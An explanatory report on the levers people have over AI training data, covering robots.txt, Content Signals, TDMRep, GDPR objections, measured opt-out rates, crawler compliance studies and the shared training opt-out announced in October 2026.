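# Personal data stores, opt-outs and licences as levers over AI model training

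## How training data reaches a model, and where a person can refuse

Training data is the text, images, sound and video from which a developer builds an AI model. Much of the data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, comes from the public web. Most of the people who wrote those pages were not thinking of AI. Some object to the use, while others would agree if they were paid or could set conditions. A person who wants to refuse or bargain can edit a file to tell crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) to stay away, enter a work on a list of refusals, attach a licence that software can read, or keep personal data in storage that only permitted applications may open. AI companies also provide their own opt-out settings and objection forms.

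Personal data stores, opt-outs and licences act at different stages of building a model, and at some stages a refusal comes too late to have any effect.

### One web page

Suppose a retired teacher publishes a thousand-word essay on pruning plum trees, on a blog that a large hosting company runs.

A crawler has to fetch a web page before a model can be trained on it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own training crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Many developers also rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a free archive of the web. According to Common Crawl, its crawler obeys robots.txt, the public text file in which a website tells named crawlers which pages they may fetch. The file cannot block a crawler that ignores it. Common Crawl's crawler also ranks addresses by their place in the web's network of links, so it may never visit a blog that nobody links to. The monthly run described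 in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lasted from 2 to 18 June and collected 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains.

From then on two copies of the essay exist, and the teacher controls only one. Developers still use old archives. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, used 104 crawls from 2013 to 2024 for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). A robots.txt rule written in 2026 has no effect on a copy made in 2019 unless the developer looks up the rule and applies it to that copy. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, OpenAI commits to applying refusals addressed to GPTBot to the domains in public datasets, where it can find them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, describes how ClaudeBot behaves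 but mentions no such check on Common Crawl. Anthropic may still run one, but a site owner has no way to know.

Next, the developer discards most of the text. For Olmo 3, simple rules against very short documents, very long ones, repetition and shopping-page boilerplate removed 76% of the pool, and a test for English removed another 2.5%. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) kept only English and Chinese pages. Both pipelines would exclude an essay in Danish, whatever its author wanted.

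Deduplication matters more to anyone who hopes to withdraw a text. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined several collections derived from Common Crawl and two containing Wikipedia, then removed 11.6% of the pool as duplicates. Deduplication normally keeps one copy of each text. If someone had pasted the teacher's essay into a gardening forum, and the blog's refusal removed the original, the forum's copy would remain, subject to the forum's rules.

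The text that remains goes into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The training program splits the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. It is close to 0 when p is close to 1 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the corpus. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the size of the corpus for the 7-billion-weight Olmo model as 5.93 trillion tokens. The essay, at some 1,300 tokens, would be one part in about 4.5 billion.

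After this step, nobody can remove the essay from the model by deleting a file. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says models retain no copies of what they learned from, but it also lists removing duplicates as a way to reduce the risk of repeating training data. *MobileLLM-R2* likewise reports removing duplicates, partly because they inflate memorisation. A model can retain something close to a copy of text that appears many times in its training data, while a text that appears once mostly just shifts the weights slightly.

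Conditions on use are also hard to apply to a trained model. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a 2024 meeting that the Internet Architecture Board, an internet standards body, held with engineers, publishers and AI companies. Participants pointed out that a model uses all of its weights for every answer and that nobody can isolate one contributor's part. A developer who wants to respect a condition such as "non-commercial only" must therefore leave the text out or train a separate model for each set of conditions.

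The developer then post-trains the model on chosen examples and feedback until it behaves as an assistant. For Olmo, post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, after a middle stage of 150 billion. Developers select, commission or generate most of this material, so a website rule affects little of it.

A chatbot can still use the essay after its model has been trained. When someone asks about plum trees, the product may fetch the page and give its text to the model for that one answer. This is called grounding, and it does not change the model's weights. OpenAI uses separate agents for it: OAI-SearchBot builds the search index, and ChatGPT-User opens pages when a user's question calls for them. The teacher could therefore refuse GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. A change to the search rule takes effect in about a day, but a change to the training rule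 affects only models trained later. Companies differ on whether robots.txt applies to fetches that a user triggers. OpenAI warns that it may not. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, generally ignores robots.txt for these fetches, while Anthropic promises that its bots respect it.

### One chat message

The teacher now asks a chatbot for help with a letter to a landlord. The message goes directly to the company rather than through a crawler, so robots.txt doesn't apply. Whether the company uses the message for training depends on its terms and the teacher's account settings.

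Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, conversations from individual accounts may go into training unless the user opts out, while business customers stay out unless they opt in. An opt-out covers new conversations. Anthropic offers individual users a similar switch, and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes the path of a chat whose owner has left it on. The company detaches the chat from the user's ID and applies tools that filter or obscure sensitive details. It may then keep the result in its training pipeline for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

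Turning off Anthropic's model improvement setting excludes both new and stored chats from future training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, this does not affect training that has already begun or models that already exist. Anthropic may still use chats flagged by safety classifiers to train its internal safety models, and a user who clicks a feedback button sends Anthropic material regardless of the setting.

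An opt-out therefore has to come before training starts, for chats as well as web pages. Anthropic's crawler rule likewise describes an opt-out as a request to exclude a site's "future materials". The deadline can fall close to a model's release. OpenAI gathered some of the data for GPT-6 Astra as recently as 6 August 2026 and put the model on the EU market on 3 September.

### Sources that a website rule cannot reach

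Common Crawl supplies 76% of the Olmo 3 corpus. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that reuses the corpus, lists 13.6% as scientific PDFs, 6.9% as code, and the rest as mathematical text, research papers and English Wikipedia (0.04%). Companies that keep their training data private draw on more sources than these.

Books are one such source. Anthropic lists "acquired physical texts" for Claude Opus 5, and a file on a web server cannot control the use of printed books. Licensed material is another. OpenAI's partnerships can bring in archives that the public cannot see, and both companies obtain private datasets from third parties. A newspaper can block every AI crawler and still sell its archive, and a reporter who wrote for it may have no say in either decision.

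Developers also pay people to create new data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) calls this commissioning and gives the example of a firm that connects AI laboratories with specialists who write training material for an hourly fee. Consent is least in doubt here, since the contributor knows the purpose and is paid. The paper compares commissioning with a much looser arrangement, in which a platform collects its users' posts under its terms of service and later licenses them, as Reddit did with Google.

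Models write a growing share of training data. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If the teacher's essay helped to train GPT-5.4, it has also contributed very slightly to GPT-6 Astra, even if she has since withdrawn it from that model's training. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that opting out fails partly because, by the second or third generation of models, nobody can trace the people whose work made the synthetic text possible.

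### Four kinds of lever

| Lever | Who sets it | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler rules, chiefly robots.txt | The administrator of the website | Nobody, by force of the file alone; each crawler's operator decides, unless a law backs the rule |
| Registry: a central list of works, sites or people whose owners refuse a use | The rightholder or the person concerned | Developers who have agreed to check the list, or whom a law obliges to |
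| Machine-readable licence: terms such as a price or a training ban, in a form that crawlers can act on | The publisher or other rightholder | Operators who accept the terms, and others as far as copyright or contract law binds them |
| Personal data store: online storage under one person's control | The individual | Every application that asks the store for data, because the store can withhold it; nobody who already has a copy |

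A company's own settings and objection forms work alongside these, each within one company.

Some levers apply to a location and others to the work itself. Robots.txt applies to a location, and the blog's host, not the teacher, may control the file. Consent that a platform or host sets for its users, often by default, is called delegated consent. Participants at the 2024 workshop noted that one file per site cannot express the wishes of thousands of authors on a service such as YouTube, and that the rule does not follow text copied elsewhere. A note embedded in the work moves with it, but software routinely strips such notes to save space or protect privacy. Registries avoid this problem by computing a fingerprint from the work itself, which can identify a copy wherever it appears. This has worked well for commercial music, but several participants doubted that it would scale to the whole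 internet.

### Copyright, personal data and consent

Copyright and data-protection law determine when someone must obey a refusal, and they protect different people. Copyright belongs to the author of a work or to whoever has acquired the rights. It covers the wording or image, but not the facts and usually not the style. Data-protection law covers information about an identifiable living person, whoever wrote it down. If the plum-tree essay names a neighbour and describes his illness, the teacher holds the copyright in that sentence and the neighbour has the data-protection claim.

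Under an opt-in rule, others may use a person's data only if that person agrees, whereas an opt-out rule lets them use it unless the person refuses. The data of people who do nothing can therefore be used under opt-out but not under opt-in. Hutiri and colleagues argue that an opt-out rule amounts to opting people in by default. A company can also change the default for its existing users. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records Anthropic doing this when it revised its privacy policy in August 2025.

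Copyright is opt-in by default, because copying normally requires permission, but there are exceptions. The main one in the United States is fair use, which courts decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. AI developers claim fair use for training, and rightholders dispute that claim. The EU has a text and data mining exception, which allows automated copying for analysis unless the rightholder has reserved that use, so rightholders who object must opt out.

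Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground to process personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". To use legitimate interest, the company does not need consent, but it must have a lawful aim, need the data for that aim, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. OpenAI relies on this ground for training. People can object, but they must make the request themselves. OpenAI asks them for details such as their name, the relevant web addresses or examples of the model's output, and may weigh the request against freedom of expression.

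### Three questions, and a small calculation

Whether a lever achieves anything depends on whether the person's wish is expressed, whether it is honoured, and whether leaving the data out changes the model.

Whether someone has expressed a refusal is the easiest thing to check, since anyone can read a robots.txt file or count the entries in a registry. Whether a developer has honoured it is much harder to check, because that requires provenance, the record of where each piece of training data came from, who made it and on what terms the developer obtained it. Outsiders rarely get that record. EU law now requires a public summary of training content. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one. The published summaries give an individual little help in checking whether a refusal was honoured.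 AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that none of the summaries it assessed named the specific websites crawled, and most omitted which Common Crawl archive the developer had used.

To measure how opt-outs change a model, researchers can train one version on all the data and another only on data whose owners have not opted out. The difference in performance between the two is called the data compliance gap. Leaving data out could also change a model's knowledge and values without changing its test scores.

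Some invented numbers show how the first two questions combine. Imagine a hundred websites with equal amounts of text, of which five refuse training. Ten developers crawl them, and eight comply. Half of the refused text survives as copies on sites that allow training. Each of the eight compliant developers starts by losing 5% of the text and gets half of it back through the copies, for a net loss of 2.5%. The other two lose nothing. The average loss is 2%:

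5% refused × 80% compliance × 50% not copied elsewhere = 2%

Perfect compliance would raise that only to 2.5%. At the 2024 workshop, one AI vendor seemed unworried by refusals because "there are plenty of tokens available", which is understandable given these figures.

The result depends heavily on which sites refuse. If the five sites are large and hold 20% of the text between them, the same calculation gives 8%. An average can also hide a concentrated loss. If the refusing sites include nearly everything online about one town, or in one small language, and little of it exists elsewhere, a compliant developer's model could lose most of its knowledge of that town or language while its training corpus shrank by only a couple of per cent.

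## Robots.txt: who refuses AI training, and which crawlers obey

Most websites already have a robots.txt file, because search engines have followed the convention for decades. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed it in 1994, when site owners mainly wanted to stop early web robots from overloading their servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force made it a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports a file with at least one instruction on 94% of 12 million sites in July 2025. Many of these files contain no instructions about AI. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that 467 of 569 startups' files named no AI crawler on 7 October 2026.

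### How the file works

A robots.txt file is plain text, divided into groups. Each group opens with one or more User-agent lines, which name the crawlers it applies to. Below them come Disallow and Allow lines, each giving the beginning of a path on the site. The retired teacher with the plum-tree essay might publish this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
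Allow: /drafts/plums/
```

A crawler follows the group of rules that names it or, if there is none, the group marked with an asterisk. GPTBot and CCBot (Common Crawl's crawler) each have a named group that disallows "/", so they may fetch nothing, because every path on a site begins with a slash. Crawlers without their own group may fetch the published essays, since no rule matches those paths. They may not fetch the drafts, except those about plums. Two rules match the plum pages, and the longer one applies: "/drafts/plums/" has 14 characters and "/drafts/" has 8.

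A crawler that finds a group under its own name ignores the asterisk group, which surprises some site owners. If the teacher added a ClaudeBot group that blocked only her photographs, ClaudeBot could read all her drafts unless she repeated the drafts rule in that group.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so a site that wants to block a crawler must refuse its connections itself or have a network company such as Cloudflare do so.

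The asterisk group also covers search engines. An owner who wants to stay in Google's results but out of AI training therefore has to list the AI crawlers by name, and, as *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out, owners can list only the bots they know about. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on the largest websites in C4, a widely used corpus of web text. In April 2024, sites that completely barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the text from those websites. The figure was 13.3% for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, 4.9% for Cohere and 4.1% for Meta. The gap between OpenAI and the others probably arose because more site owners had heard of its crawler, GPTBot, and not because they trusted OpenAI less.

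News publishers also block newer crawlers less often. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, checks about 500 publishers' sites for 63 crawler names. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 38.1% of the sites bar GPTBot, 13.4% bar DeepSeekBot and 6.3% bar Grok. Publishers' lists also go out of date. On these sites, 34.2% bar "anthropic-ai" and 30.3% bar "Claude-Web", but neither name is among the three crawlers that Anthropic now documents, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Only 18.3% bar Claude-User, which is one of the three. The shared training opt-out, which four AI companies backed in October 2026, replaces the list of names with a single group for the companies that take part.

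### Refusing a use instead of a crawler

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than 20% of web domains, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. The owner adds a line to robots.txt, for example:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The "search" field covers search indexes, "ai-input" covers text that a model receives while answering a question, and "ai-train" covers training. Each is set to yes or no, and leaving one out states no preference. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare added a fourth field, "use", in July 2026. It sets how much a bot may keep and republish, from "immediate" (store nothing) through "reference" (index the page, quote excerpts and link back) to "full" (summarise and reproduce).

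A Content-Signal line does not block crawlers from fetching a page, so the owner relies on the crawler's operator to keep the text out of a training corpus. The owner cannot detect a violation from server logs, because a permitted search visit and a forbidden training visit begin with the same request.

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets copyright owners reserve their rights under the text and data mining exception in EU copyright law. They can do so in a file on the site, a header sent with each page, or a tag in the page's code. A World Wide Web Consortium community group published the final version in May 2024, but the protocol is not on the consortium's standards track.

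Few sites have adopted TDMRep. The IPTC found its file on nine publishers' sites, and eight of those also barred at least one tracked crawler in robots.txt. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed five countries and found between 1 and 173 domains in each that had a TDMRep file with an opt-out. Robots.txt groups and Content Signals supplied more than 93% of the opt-outs in every country.

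### How many sites refuse

Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three corpora that come from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus, and another 10,000 at random from the domains that appear in all three. They used the Internet Archive's monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file from January 2016 to April 2024. According to Lawenda's summary, 26.5% of the top 2,000 domains had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of the random sample.

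Most of these refusals were new. In mid-2023, sites that fully barred at least one of the AI organisations held about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora. By April 2024 they held 5% to 7%. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The rise began right after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, the name that site owners use to refuse Google's AI training. These percentages include sites that barred only one organisation, so most developers would have lost access to a much smaller share.

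In October 2026, Lawenda crawled ordinary websites whose domains Common Crawl had recorded between July and September under the country codes of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, with some extra sources for Poland. Of these, 3,445,751 responded. He counted a site as opting out if it blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, set "ai-train=no", made a TDMRep reservation, used a "noai" tag, or stated a refusal in plain words in robots.txt or a similar file. By this definition, 45,837 sites (1.3%) opted out. The rate was lowest in Germany (0.70%) and highest in the Czech Republic (3.82%).

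News publishers refuse far more often. Of the IPTC's publishers, 41.3% bar CCBot, and 250 of 509 bar at least one of the 63 tracked crawlers. The second figure slightly overstates refusal of AI training, because the list includes general crawlers such as Microsoft's bingbot. Publishers tend to bar either none of the 63 (259 publishers) or more than twenty (123).

Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7% of 11,100 top landing pages bar AI crawlers by name, and another 27.2% bar every bot, including AI crawlers. Lawenda left such blanket bans out of his main count. Including them raises his range only to 1.19–4.03%, partly because a site that bars every bot also bars CCBot and so rarely appears on a list made from Common Crawl's records.

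| Sample | Sites | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, top corpus domains, April 2024 | 2,000 | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues, random corpus domains, April 2024 | 10,000 | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 3.4% |
| Lawenda, five national lists, October 2026 | 3,445,751 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% to 3.82% |
| Zyte, top landing pages, 2026 | 11,100 | AI crawlers barred by name | 12.7% |
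| IPTC, publishers | 509 | At least one of 63 names barred | 49.1% |

Much of the difference comes from popularity. Lawenda found that sites on Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. A news publisher also has an archive it could sell, and usually has staff to maintain its robots.txt. Even within news, reputable sites refuse much more often than sites that spread misinformation. The IPTC does not explain how it chose its publishers, so its percentages may not hold for the whole news industry. However, Lawenda cites a Reuters Institute count in which 48% of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

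Owners of small sites may have good reasons to leave robots.txt unchanged. Lawenda suggests that some want AI search to find them. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton that found news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. A small business such as a plumber would run a similar risk, and has no archive to license to AI companies.

### Who writes the refusal

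Many websites use a robots.txt written by the company that hosts them or supplies their shop software, not by their owners. Lawenda compared the files with companies' known templates and with one another to find out who had set each opt-out. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list, and 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

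Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from shops that use software from one company, Shoptet, which runs many small online shops. By default, the software allows search and refuses training, and it writes the matching Content-Signal line into the shop's robots.txt. Lawenda looked up 25 shops in Common Crawl's archive and found that the line had appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops now have it. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. In Poland, 95.2% of the 2,558 shops on the IdoSell platform block AI crawlers, because IdoSell blocks them unless the merchant changes the setting.

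Few website owners switch on a refusal that is off by default. Between 0.32% and 2.09% of the sites Cloudflare serves use its ready-made robots.txt that refuses AI training. Squarespace, a website builder, offers a similar switch, which is on for 0.19% of its live sites in the survey. By contrast, default settings reach 60% to 95% of a platform's sites.

Lawenda calls the result delegated consent. A Shoptet shop's refusal may match its owner's wishes, but the owner may never have seen the setting. About 1% of Shoptet shops have a line that permits every use, so at least a few merchants seem to have changed the setting. The absence of a rule is equally hard to interpret, because a shop whose platform writes no AI rule stays open to training, and its owner may not know that either. It is also unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision under EU copyright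 law.

The 15% to 78% range probably overstates the role of defaults, because lists built on Common Crawl mostly omit sites that bar CCBot and so miss owners who chose to block it themselves. Lawenda measured the difference in Slovakia, whose registry publishes every domain name. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 7,787 responded and 4.30% of those opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Defaults accounted for 30% of the opt-outs in the random sample and 71% on the list.

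Lawenda could not see blocking inside a network such as Cloudflare's, because it doesn't appear in robots.txt. Intermediaries may therefore block crawlers for more sites than these figures suggest.

### Which crawlers obey

The best evidence on which training crawlers obey robots.txt comes from test websites that Liu and colleagues set up for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024). Seven crawlers obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. Lawenda's Slovak sample separately supports the finding that CCBot obeys. In that sample, 2.75% of the sites missing from Common Crawl's list barred CCBot, compared with 0.35% of the sites on it.

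Less well-known crawlers complied with robots.txt less often. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 third-party crawlers, which are separate from those built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one requested it and obeyed.

Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 130 declared bots, meaning bots that identify themselves, in one university's server logs. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, they found that compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. This suggests that crawlers are less likely to obey refusals of AI training than milder rules, because these refusals usually close the whole site, which is the strictest rule. However, a university's visitors may not be typical of the web, and the findings may not apply to bots that don't identify themselves.

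Any crawler can give a false name or none. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found one doing so in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. They put pages with unique codes on their own servers, asked AI services about the pages between September and November 2026, and matched the answers to the server logs. Requests from xAI, the company behind Grok, arrived under the name of an ordinary web browser, from more than a thousand networks. The median question produced six requests. A site owner reading the logs would have no simple way to tell these requests from those of human visitors.

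The study covered fetchers that load a page for a live answer, so its robots.txt results are weak evidence about training crawlers. Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT-User and none they could trace to xAI. Their test sites admitted every crawler, so they observed fetchers failing to read the rules, not breaking them.

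OpenAI seems to have changed its policy on whether ChatGPT-User, ChatGPT's assistant crawler, obeys robots.txt. Liu and colleagues found that the crawler requested and obeyed the file when they prompted it to visit their sites. PPC Land reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed from its documentation the promise that ChatGPT-User would comply. GPTBot's compliance is also company policy, and OpenAI could withdraw it in the same way, except where a law backs the refusal.

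TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, measured how live fetchers behave on sites that ban them. Its *State of the Bots* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. According to PPC Land's summary, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached addresses that the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did this on nearly half of the European sites that named them. The 15% covers page fetchers, so it doesn't estimate how often training crawlers disobey. TollBit also counts every visit to a disallowed address as a bypass, even when the operator has stated that robots.txt may not apply to fetches that a user starts.

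TollBit also sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it gains when publishers conclude that robots.txt does not work. Its sample is large but may be unusual. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026) reports that the sample covers 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit found much heavier scraping in Europe than in North America, but data from Cloudflare and from DataDome, a company that blocks bots, did not show the same gap.

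A chatbot can sometimes repeat a page's content without visiting the site. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), Seiden, Kim and colleagues built 20 websites that showed each visiting scraper slightly different facts. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites and could tell from the answers which scraper had supplied the text. Several chatbots repeated details that only a search engine's crawler had received. Once a search engine or chatbot company had indexed a page, neither barring scrapers in robots.txt nor taking the site offline did much to keep it out of the answers.

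### Refusals that come after the crawl

Training can use stored copies of web pages, and a new robots.txt rule does not affect copies already in Common Crawl's archive. The text in C4 dates from April 2019, RefinedWeb's from 2008 to February 2023, and Dolma's from May 2020 to June 2023. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so nobody could have refused it by name while these corpora were being collected.

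Longpre's percentages estimate how much of the text in the three corpora a new, fully obedient crawl would lose. The 5% to 7% of tokens that sites had restricted by April 2024 remain in every copy downloaded earlier.

Many sites that refuse AI training still admit CCBot, the Common Crawl crawler that supplies a large share of the world's training text. Among the sites in Lawenda's survey that blocked a named AI crawler, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. If a teacher blocks GPTBot but not CCBot, she has refused only OpenAI, and other companies can still take her essay from Common Crawl's archive.

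Shoptet's default has the same gap. Its line refuses training but doesn't block any path, so CCBot is still allowed to collect the shops' pages, and the refusal only has an effect if developers who later download those pages honour it. Developers could check for the refusal because Common Crawl also archives robots.txt files, which Lawenda used to date Shoptet's change. They can also apply current robots.txt rules to old crawls, as the makers of the Swiss model Apertus did, but a site whose domain has lapsed may have no current file.

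A refusal that comes after a crawl can still be respected if the dataset contains only links to images, because the images have to be downloaded separately. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions extracted from Common Crawl. They requested robots.txt files from the servers behind the 50 domains that supplied the most images, and found that about 353,000 files named CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. They suspect that the owners refused after Common Crawl had archived the pages. That may be right, but images are often stored on a different company's server from the pages that display them, so CCBot could have followed the page's rules and never requested the image. The number also exaggerates how many owners objected, since the large image hosts spread their files over thousands of server names.

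CommonPool contains links to images rather than the images themselves, so every developer who uses it has to download the images again and can read the current robots.txt file first.

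## The shared training opt-out of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would treat a single robots.txt group, `__usage_ai-training`, as refusing AI training by all of them, so site owners don't have to list each company's crawler. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification, and Anthropic is adopting it too. Kelley took the definition of training from a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has spent nearly two years trying to agree on a fuller set of terms.

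### The AI Preferences group

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025, chaired by Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, who had reported on the 2024 workshop about the weaknesses of robots.txt. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), Alissa Cooper, director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, traces the group partly to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, whose signatories promise to follow machine-readable refusals.

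The charter of the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* group calls for a vocabulary of uses, a way to attach preferences about those uses to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. It excludes enforcement, registries and the auditing of training data. Even a finished standard would therefore give a site owner no way to check whether a developer had complied.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) currently lists three uses: AI Training, AI Use and Search. A site can allow or disallow each one, and any use it doesn't mention counts as "unknown". If two statements about the same page conflict, the more restrictive one applies. A contract would probably override both, so a newspaper could refuse training in general and still license its archive to one developer.

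The second draft deals with attachment. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a new Content-Usage line, which a server can send with each page or put in robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

This file lets every crawler fetch everything and asks all of them not to train on it. It closely resembles Cloudflare's Content Signals.

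### Why "search" was harder to define than "training"

The group expected to finish by September 2025. That month it made a last call, the final request for objections before a document advances, and several participants objected to the whole approach. The drafts then let publishers state preferences about AI in general. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) summarises the main criticism, which was that AI is a technique rather than a purpose, so refusing AI is a little like refusing the Python programming language. Search engines, translation tools and screen readers all use AI. The group decided to name purposes instead, and proposed "foundation model production", "AI output" and "search".

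Training is the easiest of these to distinguish, because it changes the model. Keller and Thomson define it as using a file "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record worries that a broad definition would cover spam filters and tools that detect child abuse images. Others feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer trains a model to sort documents and later uses it to write them. A poll in April favoured the broader definition, but the September draft covers only generative models and excludes training for exclusively non-generative tasks.

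Search caused more trouble because a search engine also trains models on the pages it indexes, for instance to rank them. A publisher who wants to appear in search results but not in a chatbot's training data needs a category that permits training for search but not for chatbots. Under the current definition, a search application must link to the original page, may show excerpts that help people judge relevance, and may not generate summaries. It may train models on the pages if it uses those models only for search. Participants also argued over whether a translated excerpt counts as an excerpt. In one poll, 75% voted to drop the requirement that excerpts be verbatim.

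The hardest category covers pages that a model reads while it writes an answer. Some participants wanted this preference most, because an answer can replace the visit that a search result would have brought. They complained of "Frankenstein recipes" assembled from several sites. Another participant replied that control over what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. It is also unsettled whether a user who pastes a link into a chatbot has provided the page "directly", which would put the page outside the category.

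The group has repeatedly removed and restored this category. Open Future (2026) describes an earlier round in which two positions "proved to be irreconcilable" and the editors kept a broad category in the draft. The "AI output" proposal then failed, and by March 2026 the chairs had removed the disputed terms. The September 2026 version restored a broad category, called AI Use, with a note that the section lacks consensus. The group has missed its original deadline and a later one in August 2026.

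### Kelley's draft, line by line

Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, took the training definition and left the rest of the vocabulary alone. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a purpose instead of a crawler, and no crawler uses that name. The second line states a preference against training on any page of the site. The third makes an exception for the press kit, where it overrides the second because it is the longer match. An Allow line in this group expresses a preference in favour of training, rather than only lifting a ban as it does in an ordinary group.

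A group marked with an asterisk does not express the shared preference. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that a file without a `__usage_ai-training` group states no preference, and that no robots.txt file had such a group when Kelley published the draft. The retired teacher's file, which blocks GPTBot and CCBot, would therefore express no shared preference until she added the group. The same is true of the 27.2% of top landing pages that, by Zyte's count, bar every bot. Those bans still keep away crawlers that obey robots.txt, but a developer who obtains a copy elsewhere would not learn from them that the owner objects to training.

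The draft's main practical advantage is that crawlers' existing software can read it. Google's robots.txt parser, the program that interprets the file, drops lines it does not recognise, so it would discard a Content-Usage line, but it already recognises User-Agent, Allow and Disallow. A parser normally takes a crawler's name and a page's address and returns yes or no. A developer can give it `__usage_ai-training` in place of the crawler's name to check whether training is allowed. The developer must first check that a group with that name exists, because the parser otherwise uses the asterisk group.

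The new group does not control crawling, so a company may still fetch a page for its search index, read the shared training opt-out and keep the page out of its training data. According to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, the draft allows, but does not require, a crawler that collects only training data to skip pages that have been opted out. An owner who wants to reduce server load still needs the older rules.

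### What each company has promised

Anthropic was the first of the four to report that it had begun implementation. Kelley told the working group's mailing list that the company "has already started implementing support for this draft", but gave no completion date. Sasson notes Kelley's warning that support across all of Anthropic's services will take time.

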